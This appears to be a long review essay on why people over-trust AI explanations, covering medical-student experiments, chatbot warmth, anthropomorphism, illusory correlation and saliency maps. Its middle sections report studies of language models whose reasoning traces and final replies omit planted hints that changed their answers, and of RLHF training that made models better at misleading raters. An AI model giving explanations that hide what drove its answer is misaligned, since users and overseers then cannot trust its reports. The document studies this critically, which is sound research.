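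Some results with AI look similar. Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with an AI usually kept their own answer, even when the AI was right. This is evidence against the assumption that people believe whatever a machine tells them.

But Mercier's argument depends on conditions like those in which the checks developed, when people lived in small groups, knew one another's records and could argue back. He accepts that the cues people rely on can mislead them in a new environment. Similarly, Sperber and colleagues suggest that people are mainly vigilant towards those they deal with face to face, so they may not notice that a belief shared across a society comes from a single source.

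Sperber and colleagues discuss search engines as a new environment. Most people who use Google know little about how it ranks pages, but they have seen it give useful results. They treat a high rank only as a reason to look at a page first, and can then judge the page in the usual ways. A chatbot can remove the step of judging the page. If it gives an answer and reasons without linking to a source, the reader has only the system's own text to judge.

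### What each check finds in a language model's answer

People judge competence partly by how someone talks. A person who uses the right terms, goes into detail and rarely hesitates has usually studied the subject, because it is hard to learn to talk like a cardiologist without learning some cardiology. A language model learns this manner from text and can use it even when its answer is wrong. People also infer one ability from another, so they expect a friend who is fussy about grammar to write good sentences. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, who argue that people make the same kind of inference about language models. This inference will mislead them wherever a model's strengths and weaknesses do not go together as a person's would.

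People judge a speaker's goodwill by looking for a motive to deceive. A chatbot does not profit from a sale, which is some reason to trust it because it rules out the most familiar kind of lie. But looking for a motive misses a problem with how chatbots are trained. Developers commonly train them on people's ratings of their replies, which rewards whatever the raters find convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that such training made people with limited time more likely to approve wrong answers, although it did not make the models better at the tasks.

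An explanation can agree with almost everything a reader believes and still support a wrong answer. It often repeats the facts of the case correctly, adds some accurate general knowledge, and goes wrong only in the step that leads to the conclusion. A reader who recognizes the true statements may take them as a sign that the conclusion is sound too. If the reader has no opinion on the question, the conclusion won't contradict anything they believe.

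Judging the argument should be the best protection against being misled, because a bad argument is bad whoever gives it. It also helps that most people find it hard to invent a detailed, coherent case for a false answer on the spot. A language model can do this in seconds for almost any answer, so a good-sounding argument from one is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. Readers have to find any mistake themselves, but they often consult an AI about subjects they don't know well enough to do that.

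### Whether an AI's answer is testimony

Reid and Hume were writing about human speakers, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can give testimony. One reason for doubt is that a machine cannot be held responsible for its output. Sperber and colleagues describe an assertion as a commitment to provide genuine information, which gives the hearer a reason to believe it. A friend who gives wrong directions can apologise, and people may trust her less next time. A language model has no comparable stake in being believed in future, although the company that sells it does.

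In "Artificial Speech and Its Authors" (2013), Philip Nickel proposed a way to fill this gap. He argued that programs can produce original messages that work much like assertions, and that law or convention can make somebody else responsible for them. He called this proxy speech. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in 2024, after an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate him. This kind of accountability gives readers some reason for trust, but only where a company expects to pay for mistakes. It does little for someone who asks a general chatbot about history and never discovers that the answer was wrong.

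Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller suggest a middle position in "Can Artificial Entities Assert?" (2020). They call a machine's output quasi-testimony if its makers designed it to resemble testimony and it is subject to similar standards. They also list ways machines differ from human speakers. One is that machines speak from scripts, and only in the contexts people programmed them for, which is no longer true of language models. Another is that machines make different kinds of mistakes from people. This still matters because people check for the kinds of mistakes humans make.

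If an AI's answer is not testimony, a default right to believe what people say does not automatically cover it. A reader should then treat the answer more like a thermometer reading, where honesty is not at issue but the reader still needs some reason to think the reading is accurate. Burge's version of the default right is harder to apply, because language models produce sensible messages whether or not they are rational in his sense. On Fricker's view, it matters less whether the answer counts as testimony, because the reader needs evidence about the particular source either way.

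An AI's explanation rarely removes the need to decide whether to trust the AI, because few AI explanations are proofs. A valid proof is equally good from an honest person, a liar or a machine. But if an AI recommends a drug because it is the standard treatment for heart patients, the reader can judge whether that reason supports the recommendation, but must take the AI's word that the drug is the standard treatment or look it up.

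### When an explanation is evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what an explanation must be like to justify more confidence in an answer. Let *R* mean that the AI's answer is right, *W* that it is wrong, and *E* that it comes with a fluent explanation. Then:

P(*R* given *E*) = P(*E* given *R*) × P(*R*) ÷ [P(*E* given *R*) × P(*R*) + P(*E* given *W*) × P(*W*)]

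The rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that the answer is right after reading the explanation are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(*E* given *R*) ÷ P(*E* given *W*). If fluent explanations are equally common for right and wrong answers, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Suppose an AI is right in 73 of 100 cases, and 60% of its explanations are fluent, whether the answer is right or wrong. Fluent explanations then accompany 43.8 right answers and 16.2 wrong ones. Of these 60 answers, 73% are right, the same as overall, so fluency is no evidence that an answer is right. Now suppose a reader thinks that fluent explanations accompany 60% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones. This implies a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the reader's odds that the answer is right from 2.7 to 8.1. The reader becomes 89% sure, which is 16 points too high.

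A reader might get the ratio of 3 from experience with people, who tend to hesitate and hedge when they are unsure. That ratio could be wrong for a language model even if it is about right for a colleague.

Other features of an explanation can have a likelihood ratio far from 1. Suppose the explanation quotes a source, and the reader looks it up. The quotation supports the answer in 90% of cases where the answer is right and 30% where it is wrong. If the quotation supports the answer, the reader should again become 89% sure, and this time the confidence is justified. If it does not, the reader should drop to 28%. The average over all 100 cases is still 73%, so if one result justifies more confidence, the other must justify less. A reader who knows how accurate an AI is and becomes more confident after every explanation must therefore be making a mistake.

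### An experiment with medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested an AI that was right about 73% of the time. They gave 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in China 15 cases each, or 3,855 decisions in all. Each case had five possible drugs, one of them correct. Students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct, then did this again after seeing the AI's advice. The more probability they put on the correct drug, the more they tended to earn.

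The advice came from GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model answered 73.4% of the questions in the test bank correctly, while the students scored 61.7% on similar questions without help. The experimenters told the students that the AI was more than 70% accurate but could be wrong, so the students started with a good estimate of its accuracy. Half of the students received explanations. Independently, half saw a single recommendation and half saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each.

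One patient, a 68-year-old man, had had a heart attack and needed a drug for his blood fats. The AI gave atorvastatin, a statin, a 70% chance of being correct and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation went through his test results and described his triglycerides, a type of blood fat, as severely raised. It said fenofibrate works particularly well for this, but statins should come first in a patient at such high risk. Most of the explanation repeated the case or stated general facts about the drugs. To judge the advice, a student had to decide whether it was right to put statins first for this patient.

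The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct drug after seeing the advice, without and then with an explanation.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 87.4% → 93.7% | 14.3% → 9.4% |
| One recommendation | 89.0% → 95.6% | 10.4% → 7.3% |
| Two choices with probabilities | 85.7% → 91.7% | 18.2% → 11.6% |

Explanations therefore raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. This is what one would expect if explanations make all advice more convincing, though Khanna and colleagues call it a paradox. The net gain was 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would reduce accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 44% of the time. So the experiment does not show that these students would have been better off without explanations.

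The effects were largest when the student and the AI disagreed. When a student's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, explanations raised the final probability on the correct drug from 74.6% to 88.4%. When the student was right and the AI was wrong, explanations lowered that probability from 35.7% to 21.3%. Even without an explanation, students who had started with the correct drug gave up most of their belief in it. Their first answers protected them from the AI's mistakes much less than Mercier's account might suggest, although it was reasonable to give a lot of weight to an AI that outperformed them.

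Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate students would have to think the AI was for their changes in belief to follow Bayes' rule. With explanations, the average was 88.2% when the AI was right and 79.2% when it was wrong, both above its true accuracy of 73%. They emphasise that the first figure is 15.2 points too high, but most of that gap was there without explanations, when the averages were 83.9% and 75.8%. Explanations added 4.3 and 3.3 points. A rough calculation from these averages gives an explanation a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 when the AI was right and 1.2 when it was wrong. The students seem to have trusted the AI too much even without explanations, and to have treated an explanation as weak evidence, far below the ratio of 3 in the example above.

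Explanations also made students more certain when the AI was wrong. The experimenters measured certainty by summing the squares of a student's five probabilities, which gives 0.2 for someone with no idea and 1 for someone who is sure. Explanations raised the average score from 0.840 to 0.886 when the AI was wrong, and from 0.890 to 0.922 when it was right.

The paper's account of why this happened is plausible but incomplete. It assumes the AI's explanations were equally persuasive for right and wrong answers, which the experimenters did not measure. Explanations also increased the change in students' beliefs more when the advice was wrong, and the paper concludes from this that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. But wrong advice contradicts a fairly competent student more often than right advice does, so a student who simply gave all advice more weight would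 show the same pattern.

### Whether stated probabilities made the harm worse

In the experiment, when the AI's advice was wrong, students who saw probabilities did 6.6 points worse with explanations than without them, while those who saw a single recommendation did only 3.1 points worse. A probability such as 70% may remind students that the AI could be wrong, but Khanna and colleagues suggest that a persuasive explanation then resolves that doubt.

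The table supports a more cautious reading. Without explanations, students who saw probabilities did much better on wrong advice than those who saw a single recommendation (18.2% against 10.4%), so their scores had more room to fall. With explanations, their scores dropped further but were still higher, at 11.6% against 7.3%. Part of this advantage may come from the second drug on the list, which would sometimes have been correct. The difference between the two drops is also small compared with the uncertainty in each (standard errors of 2.4 and 2.1 points), so it could be due to chance. The result is good evidence that showing probabilities does not cancel the effect of a misleading explanation, but weak evidence that adding them does harm.

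### The dollar estimates

Khanna and colleagues also estimate the value of different policies on explanations. Assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error, they value explaining every recommendation at $1.82 billion a year. But their own figures give about $180 billion, because a gain of 3.3 percentage points on 500 million diagnoses means 16.5 million fewer errors at $11,000 each.

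They also estimate that showing explanations only to less competent doctors would be worth 43% more than showing them to everyone. That figure uses the 4.7-point gain among the doctors who would see explanations. The other half would gain nothing, so the average gain over all doctors would be less than 2.5 points, compared with 3.3 if everyone saw explanations. There may still be a case for withholding explanations from some people. Students whose first answers were relatively accurate but unsure lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong and gained only 3.6 when it was right, for a net loss of 0.7. But this was an exploratory comparison of small groups of students answering exam questions, so it can't support a figure for the world's hospitals.

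### Longer explanations and higher confidence

While the medical experiment compared explanations with no explanations, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the explanation itself. Across two main experiments, 301 people read a question and a language model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice, on subjects such as science and law, or short-answer trivia. Most participants were not experts, so they had to rely mainly on the text.

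Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers and did not show to participants. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Their estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's confidence did. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that their explanations left out. In terms of Bayes' rule, the wording had a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than it could have had.

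In the second experiment, each explanation came in nine versions, which combined three levels of certainty in the wording with three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not come with greater accuracy. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, adds that the extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and suggests that readers take length as a sign of expertise. This is understandable, since people who know little about a subject soon run out of things to say.

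Steyvers and colleagues then tested explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, so that low-confidence answers came with tentatively worded explanations. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers can therefore use an explanation's tone sensibly if it reflects the model's confidence.

The amount of overestimation may be different in everyday use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly. Participants who assumed the questions were typical would have expected a higher figure. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, were also much weaker than those of 2026. Neither point explains why longer explanations were more convincing, because that comparison used the same questions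 at each length.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test and could choose whether to use a chatbot. Such questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

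In an experiment with 359 people, reported by Futurism, participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The difference is only 13 percentage points, compared with 37 in the windmill study. These rates cover only the questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot, and people who ask for help are probably inclined to take it. Like the windmill figures, the rates also include people who would have given the same answer anyway, which could be common with questions designed to tempt people into a particular mistake.

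Comparing chatbot users with people who had no chatbot avoids both problems. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, chatbot users were 25 percentage points more accurate than the other group when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. So wrong advice led many people to miss questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even when it had misled them.

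Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out themselves. The accuracy figures are consistent with that, but they would look much the same if people had read the chatbot's reasons carefully and found them convincing. The experiments did not compare answers with and without reasons, so they cannot show how much the reasons contributed. However, people often failed to catch errors in short problems that they could have checked with simple arithmetic, so a lack of specialist knowledge does little to explain those failures.

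Lack of effort seems to be part of the explanation. Participants who trusted AI more, who enjoyed effortful thinking less and who scored lower on a test of reasoning ability were more likely to follow wrong answers. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and told them after each question whether they had been right. This raised accuracy, but a faulty chatbot still made people do worse than they did without one.

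## Treating the AI as a person who is giving reasons

A chatbot gives its reasons in ordinary sentences and often calls itself "I". Until recently only people could do this, so readers may take the reasons as an account of how someone thought the question through, and see less need to think it through themselves. Attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human is called anthropomorphism, and people do it in response to much less than a fluent paragraph.

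### Why people see minds in shapes and programs

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle moved around a box with a flap that opened and closed like a door. When asked to write down what had happened, all but one of the students described the shapes as living things, usually people. They may not have believed that triangles have feelings. "The big one chased the small one" is much easier to write and remember than a list of positions, and people often talk this way for convenience.

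In *On Seeing Human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that three factors make anthropomorphism more likely. One is that people know more about being human than about being anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first, especially when a thing looks or acts human, and setting it aside takes effort. Another is the wish to understand and predict what is going on. Waytz and colleagues later found that people whose computers often malfunctioned were more inclined to say that the machine seemed to have its own beliefs and desires. The third is the wish for company, which is stronger in lonely people. All three apply to chatbots, which use language, give replies that are hard to predict, and are available for conversation at any hour.

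ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, used simple rules to produce its replies. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published it in 1966 with a script that imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords, split the sentence around them and put the pieces into a template. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could reply "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, exchanged a few messages with it and then asked him to leave the room.

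Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has some purpose in asking. People who used ELIZA made the same assumption, although the program had no such purpose.

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. In one of Nass's experiments, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance higher when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2023 and found that people no longer showed this politeness to a desktop computer. She suggests that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new. People may also stop treating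 chatbots socially as they get used to them, although chatbots give people far more to respond to than a desktop computer did.

### Reasons as a report of how someone decided

When a friend says she took the train because the roads were icy, she gives a reason for taking it and also describes how she decided. That description lets her listeners predict that she will drive once the ice melts. If she really took the train because she had lost her licence, icy roads are still a good reason to take it, but the prediction will be wrong.

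Listeners usually accept the second part without noticing it. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperative, with each side expecting the other to be truthful, relevant and no vaguer than necessary. Xiang, Kim and Jensen (2025), in *When the Bot Breaks the Script*, propose that people bring these expectations to generative AI. They also propose that replies which violate these expectations affect how credible the source seems, and so whether people verify what it tells them.

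A reader who treats an AI's written rationale like a person's reasons will assume that the stated reason led to the choice. Suppose an AI recommends a hotel and gives its quiet street as the reason. The reader may conclude that the AI would have picked another hotel if the street had been noisy. But if the AI tends to pick whichever hotel is listed first, that conclusion is wrong, even if the street is quiet and the hotel is a good choice.

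People are an imperfect standard for judging AI explanations, since they also misreport their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, none of them mentioned the pair's position. Researchers test language models in much the same way, by introducing a known influence and checking whether it appears in the model's explanation.

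### Testing an explanation with a planted hint

The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B. The experimenter then asks the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed the answer. The experimenter then reads the explanation to see whether it includes the professor's opinion as a reason. If it contains only arguments about the question itself, it has left out something that probably affected the answer.

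Turpin and colleagues made this method well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their written reasoning defended that choice without mentioning the pattern. In another test, the question came with a suggested wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) explains that models could still reach the correct answer, so the answer did not always depend on the preceding reasoning.

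Those models predate today's reasoning models, which developers train to produce a long reasoning trace before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the trace mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers could not assume that a long trace was complete.

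*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download and run. Young used 498 questions and counted a hint as influential when the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text to the question. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace relied on the hint. By this measure, traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, and individual models averaged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not do consistently better.

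In a second method, Young counted a trace as acknowledging the hint if it contained certain phrases, such as "professor said", and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three other language models. The two methods sometimes gave very different results.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
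| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row shows why the definition matters. Nearly every trace passed the second test, but a trace can repeat the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer as though the opinion had played no part. A reader of such a trace does not learn that the opinion changed the answer.

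DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints. The judging criteria also differed, and perhaps the version of the model did too. Young's method may also make traces look less faithful than they are. Any change to a prompt can change a model's answer, and if the new answer happens to be the hinted option, his method counts the hint as the cause. The trace then fails the test for not mentioning an influence that did not exist. Neither figure is therefore a general rate at which reasoning traces can be trusted, but in both tests many answers changed with the hint and the traces did not acknowledge it.

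The final reply matters more than the trace for most users because it is often all they read. A cruder keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised. A simpler possible explanation is that final replies are short and give reasons for an answer without describing how the model reached it. A keyword count cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a person who reads only the reply is unlikely to find out about the hint.

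Many users hint at an answer without meaning to, by including their own opinion in the question. If that opinion sways the answer and the explanation gives only arguments that sound independent of it, users will mistake what is mostly their own opinion for a second one. The professor hint is the closest of Young's tests to this situation.

Unfaithful explanations also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions between models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked whether Y is bigger than X, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the stated facts pushed the model towards "yes". Reasoning models contradicted themselves in this way less often, but they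 still did it.

### Whether readers can follow a reasoning trace

Even a trace that affects the answer may not affect it in the way a reader expects. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with simple maths problems that the models always solved correctly. They removed one sentence from a trace and had the model write a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the removed one.

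Levy and colleagues gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions each. For each question, participants saw a sentence from an AI's reasoning trace and four earlier sentences, and chose the earlier one whose removal would change it. They were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The most popular answer was correct on only 40% of the questions. People with experience of AI or a scientific background did no better.

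One problem asked how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing the earlier sentence that gave the length of a sprint made no difference, but removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. A reader would naturally trace the model's statement to the sentence about length.

This example also shows the weakness of the test. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find", which may be only a different route to the same answer. Participants were given the start of this altered sentence as a hint and had to work out which deletion had caused it. Understanding why the model answered 540 metres would be more useful. No one tried the same task with notes written by a person, where removing a filler phrase might also have effects that readers cannot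 predict.

The average combines two very different results. People were right 37.8% of the time with DeepSeek-R1 but 20.9% of the time with Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. That suggests readers found a story in the Qwen traces, but often the wrong one.

### When a chatbot sounds more like a person

If readers trust reasons partly because they seem to come from a person, a more conversational chatbot should be more convincing. Liao and Sundar (2026) tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set, received false information and rated its credibility. One reply claimed that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. According to Digital Trends, the conversational version of the chatbot made small talk, remembered details and displayed its reply gradually, as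 if typing. The flat version gave instant, impersonal replies.

Each version was tested under four verification conditions, with about 60 people in each of the eight groups. Some participants had no way to verify the reply, and some saw only a small icon warning that it might be wrong. A third set had to click a button that checked the information before they could go on, and a fourth could click it if they wished. People trusted the conversational version more. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among those who clicked the button, and about half of those who had a choice clicked it.

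Every claim in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The results show that checking lowered trust, but not that it improved calibration, because a button that made people doubt every reply equally would have done just as well. The experimenters would have needed to include true claims to find out whether people became better at telling true from false. Checking might even raise trust in true claims. The results from the required button are also better evidence than those from the optional one, because people who choose to check a claim may already doubt it.

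It is less certain why the conversational version was more convincing. The journal article attributes it to people thinking less about the shortcomings of machines, such as being mechanical and unable to make subjective judgements. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, Liao and Sundar gave a different but compatible explanation, that the chatbot made people feel another person was present.

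The warning icon's failure fits a later experiment on AI search results. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found that cues to verify did not make people more likely to verify. People were more inclined to verify when they were already sceptical, and friendly conversation may reduce that scepticism.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. A neutral and a warm chatbot gave the same facts, but the warm one began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep talking. Participants could also search the web.

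Warmth increased agreement with wrong answers (p = 0.030), which Yazan and colleagues emphasise as a sign of over-reliance. But the estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). In both cases, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree, so it seems to make every answer more convincing rather than wrong answers in particular. Warmth had no clear effect on overall accuracy, as expected when half of the answers are wrong. The study may also understate the effect of warmth, since people rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

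### First-person hedging

A human-like phrase can also make people more careful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system hedged in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because fewer people followed wrong answers. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

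This does not show that the word "I" made the difference, because two effects can be about the same size even when only one is significant. Hedging did not solve the problem either. Yazan and colleagues point out that people with the AI in Kim's experiment were still less accurate overall than people without it, although both groups could look things up elsewhere.

A chatbot's hedging is useful only if it hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Steyvers and colleagues achieved this by matching the wording to the model's confidence, but *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty.

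More detailed signs of uncertainty are not necessarily better than a plain hedge. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty for individual tokens (the words and word fragments a model produces) made people agree with the AI more without helping them find its errors. Showing it for the relations in an answer made people click fewer links and search the web less. Some of them may have treated the display as a check the system had already done. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that such experiments study cues under controlled conditions, whereas people in real conversations meet many cues at once, so a hedge may have less effect beside a friendly tone and a list of citations.

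### When human-like cues lower trust, and when they help

Sounding human can reduce trust in a system, because people trust machines partly for being unlike people. In an interview for Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *AI expert shares how to build a sharper mind* (2026), Sundar calls this the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are objective, accurate and unbiased. A chatbot with opinions and moods might lose that advantage. A human-like manner can also raise expectations that the system then fails to meet. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic and colleagues found that customers who were already angry were less satisfied with a chatbot when it seemed more human. Satisfaction may not match trust, but the finding suggests that human-like cues don't always win people over.

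Treating a system as an agent can also be useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance and used a chess program as an example. Few players could predict the program's moves from its code, but a player who assumes that the program knows the rules and wants to win can expect it to avoid most bad moves. The assumption is useful if it leads to good predictions, whether or not the program wants anything. Similarly, a person who thinks of a chatbot as eager to please will expect it to agree with a leading question, and can ask a neutral one instead. Treating the chatbot as an agent in this way doesn't require believing its account of why it agreed.

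## Finding patterns and understanding that are not there

People can see more in heatmaps and factor lists than is there. Someone who sees a heatmap coloured over a dog's face may conclude that the system recognises dogs by their faces, but the colour may be there for another reason, such as the sharp outlines around the eyes and nose. Psychologists studied a similar mistake in the 1960s, when many clinicians believed they could read a patient's character from a drawing.

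### Illusory correlation

In the Draw-a-Person test, a patient draws human figures and a psychologist looks in them for signs of the patient's personality. Loren and Jean Chapman (1967) asked clinicians which signs went with which traits. Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *Illusory Correlation*, report that 91% linked unusual eyes with suspiciousness and 82% linked a large head with intelligence, although many studies had already found no such connections. The Chapmans then showed students drawings paired at random with statements that supposedly described the people who drew them, so no feature of the drawings went with any trait. The students reported the same connections as the clinicians.

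The Chapmans called this illusory correlation, which means seeing a relation between two things that are unrelated, or less closely related than they seem. In 1969 they found it again with the Rorschach test, in which patients say what they see in inkblots. Clinicians thought that certain answers, such as feminine clothing, were signs of homosexuality, which psychiatrists then classed as a disorder. Students saw the same relation in materials the Chapmans had arranged to contain none.

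People seem to see these connections because they already associate the ideas, as they do eyes with watchfulness. King and Koehler (2000) tested this with handwriting in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*. Graphologists, who claim to read personality from handwriting, say that large writing indicates egotism and small writing modesty. Participants who knew nothing about graphology looked through 40 samples, each with an invented personality profile. When King and Koehler paired the samples and profiles at random, participants still tended to see the relations that graphologists claim. In a second experiment, large writing was almost perfectly correlated with egotism in the samples shown to one group, and just as strongly with modesty in those shown to another. Even after King and Koehler allowed for these real correlations, participants' judgements leaned towards the graphologists'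 claims.

Memory probably makes the illusion stronger. Watts and colleagues explain that people pay most attention to cases where two things occur together and neglect the other combinations. Suppose a user looks at 40 answers from an image classifier, each with a heatmap. The heatmap highlights the right object in 24 cases, and the answer is right in 18 of those. It highlights something else in the other 16 cases, and the answer is right in 12 of those. The classifier is right 75% of the time either way, so a sensible heatmap is no evidence of a right answer. But the user may remember the 18 cases where both looked right and conclude that a sensible heatmap makes a right answer more likely.

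Training does not reliably prevent people from seeing patterns that are not there. Watts and colleagues describe Dowling and Graham's study of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Undergraduates saw false connections between its scales and six of ten descriptions of behaviour. Graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw them for nine, perhaps because they had more expectations about what each scale should mean.

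Some psychologists have argued that people see more false patterns when they feel they lack control. Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky reported six experiments supporting this in *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (2008). Participants who lacked control more often saw images in random noise and false correlations in stock market information. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder found no such effect in the seven experiments in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018). They also reanalysed the earlier studies and found strong signs of publication bias, meaning that journals had tended to publish positive results. Their experiments tested belief in conspiracies, as the 2008 ones had, but not false correlations in stock market information, so they did not refute every earlier result. But feeling a lack of control is too uncertain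 a cause to explain how people read AI explanations, and the Chapmans' students saw false patterns without feeling this way.

### Heatmaps of a network that has learned nothing

A viewer usually judges a heatmap by whether it highlights what a person would look at. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that a heatmap can pass this test even when it says almost nothing about the system. Their own test works on a neural network, whose knowledge is stored in millions of numbers called weights. It has three steps:

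1. Take a trained network and make a heatmap for one image, such as a photograph of a bird.
2. Replace the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers and make the heatmap again. Continue one layer at a time towards the input, until all the weights are random and the network can no longer recognise anything.
3. Compare each new heatmap with the original, both by eye and with numerical measures of similarity.

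If a heatmap depends on what the network has learned, it should change a great deal when the network's layers are randomized. Two common methods, the plain gradient and GradCAM, passed this test. The plain gradient measures how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and GradCAM does something similar with the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation, which calculates gradients but discards the negative ones along the way, gave nearly the same picture however many layers were random, and so did a combination of it with GradCAM. A developer who used either of the last two methods to look for faults could get the same reassuring picture from a good network and a useless one.

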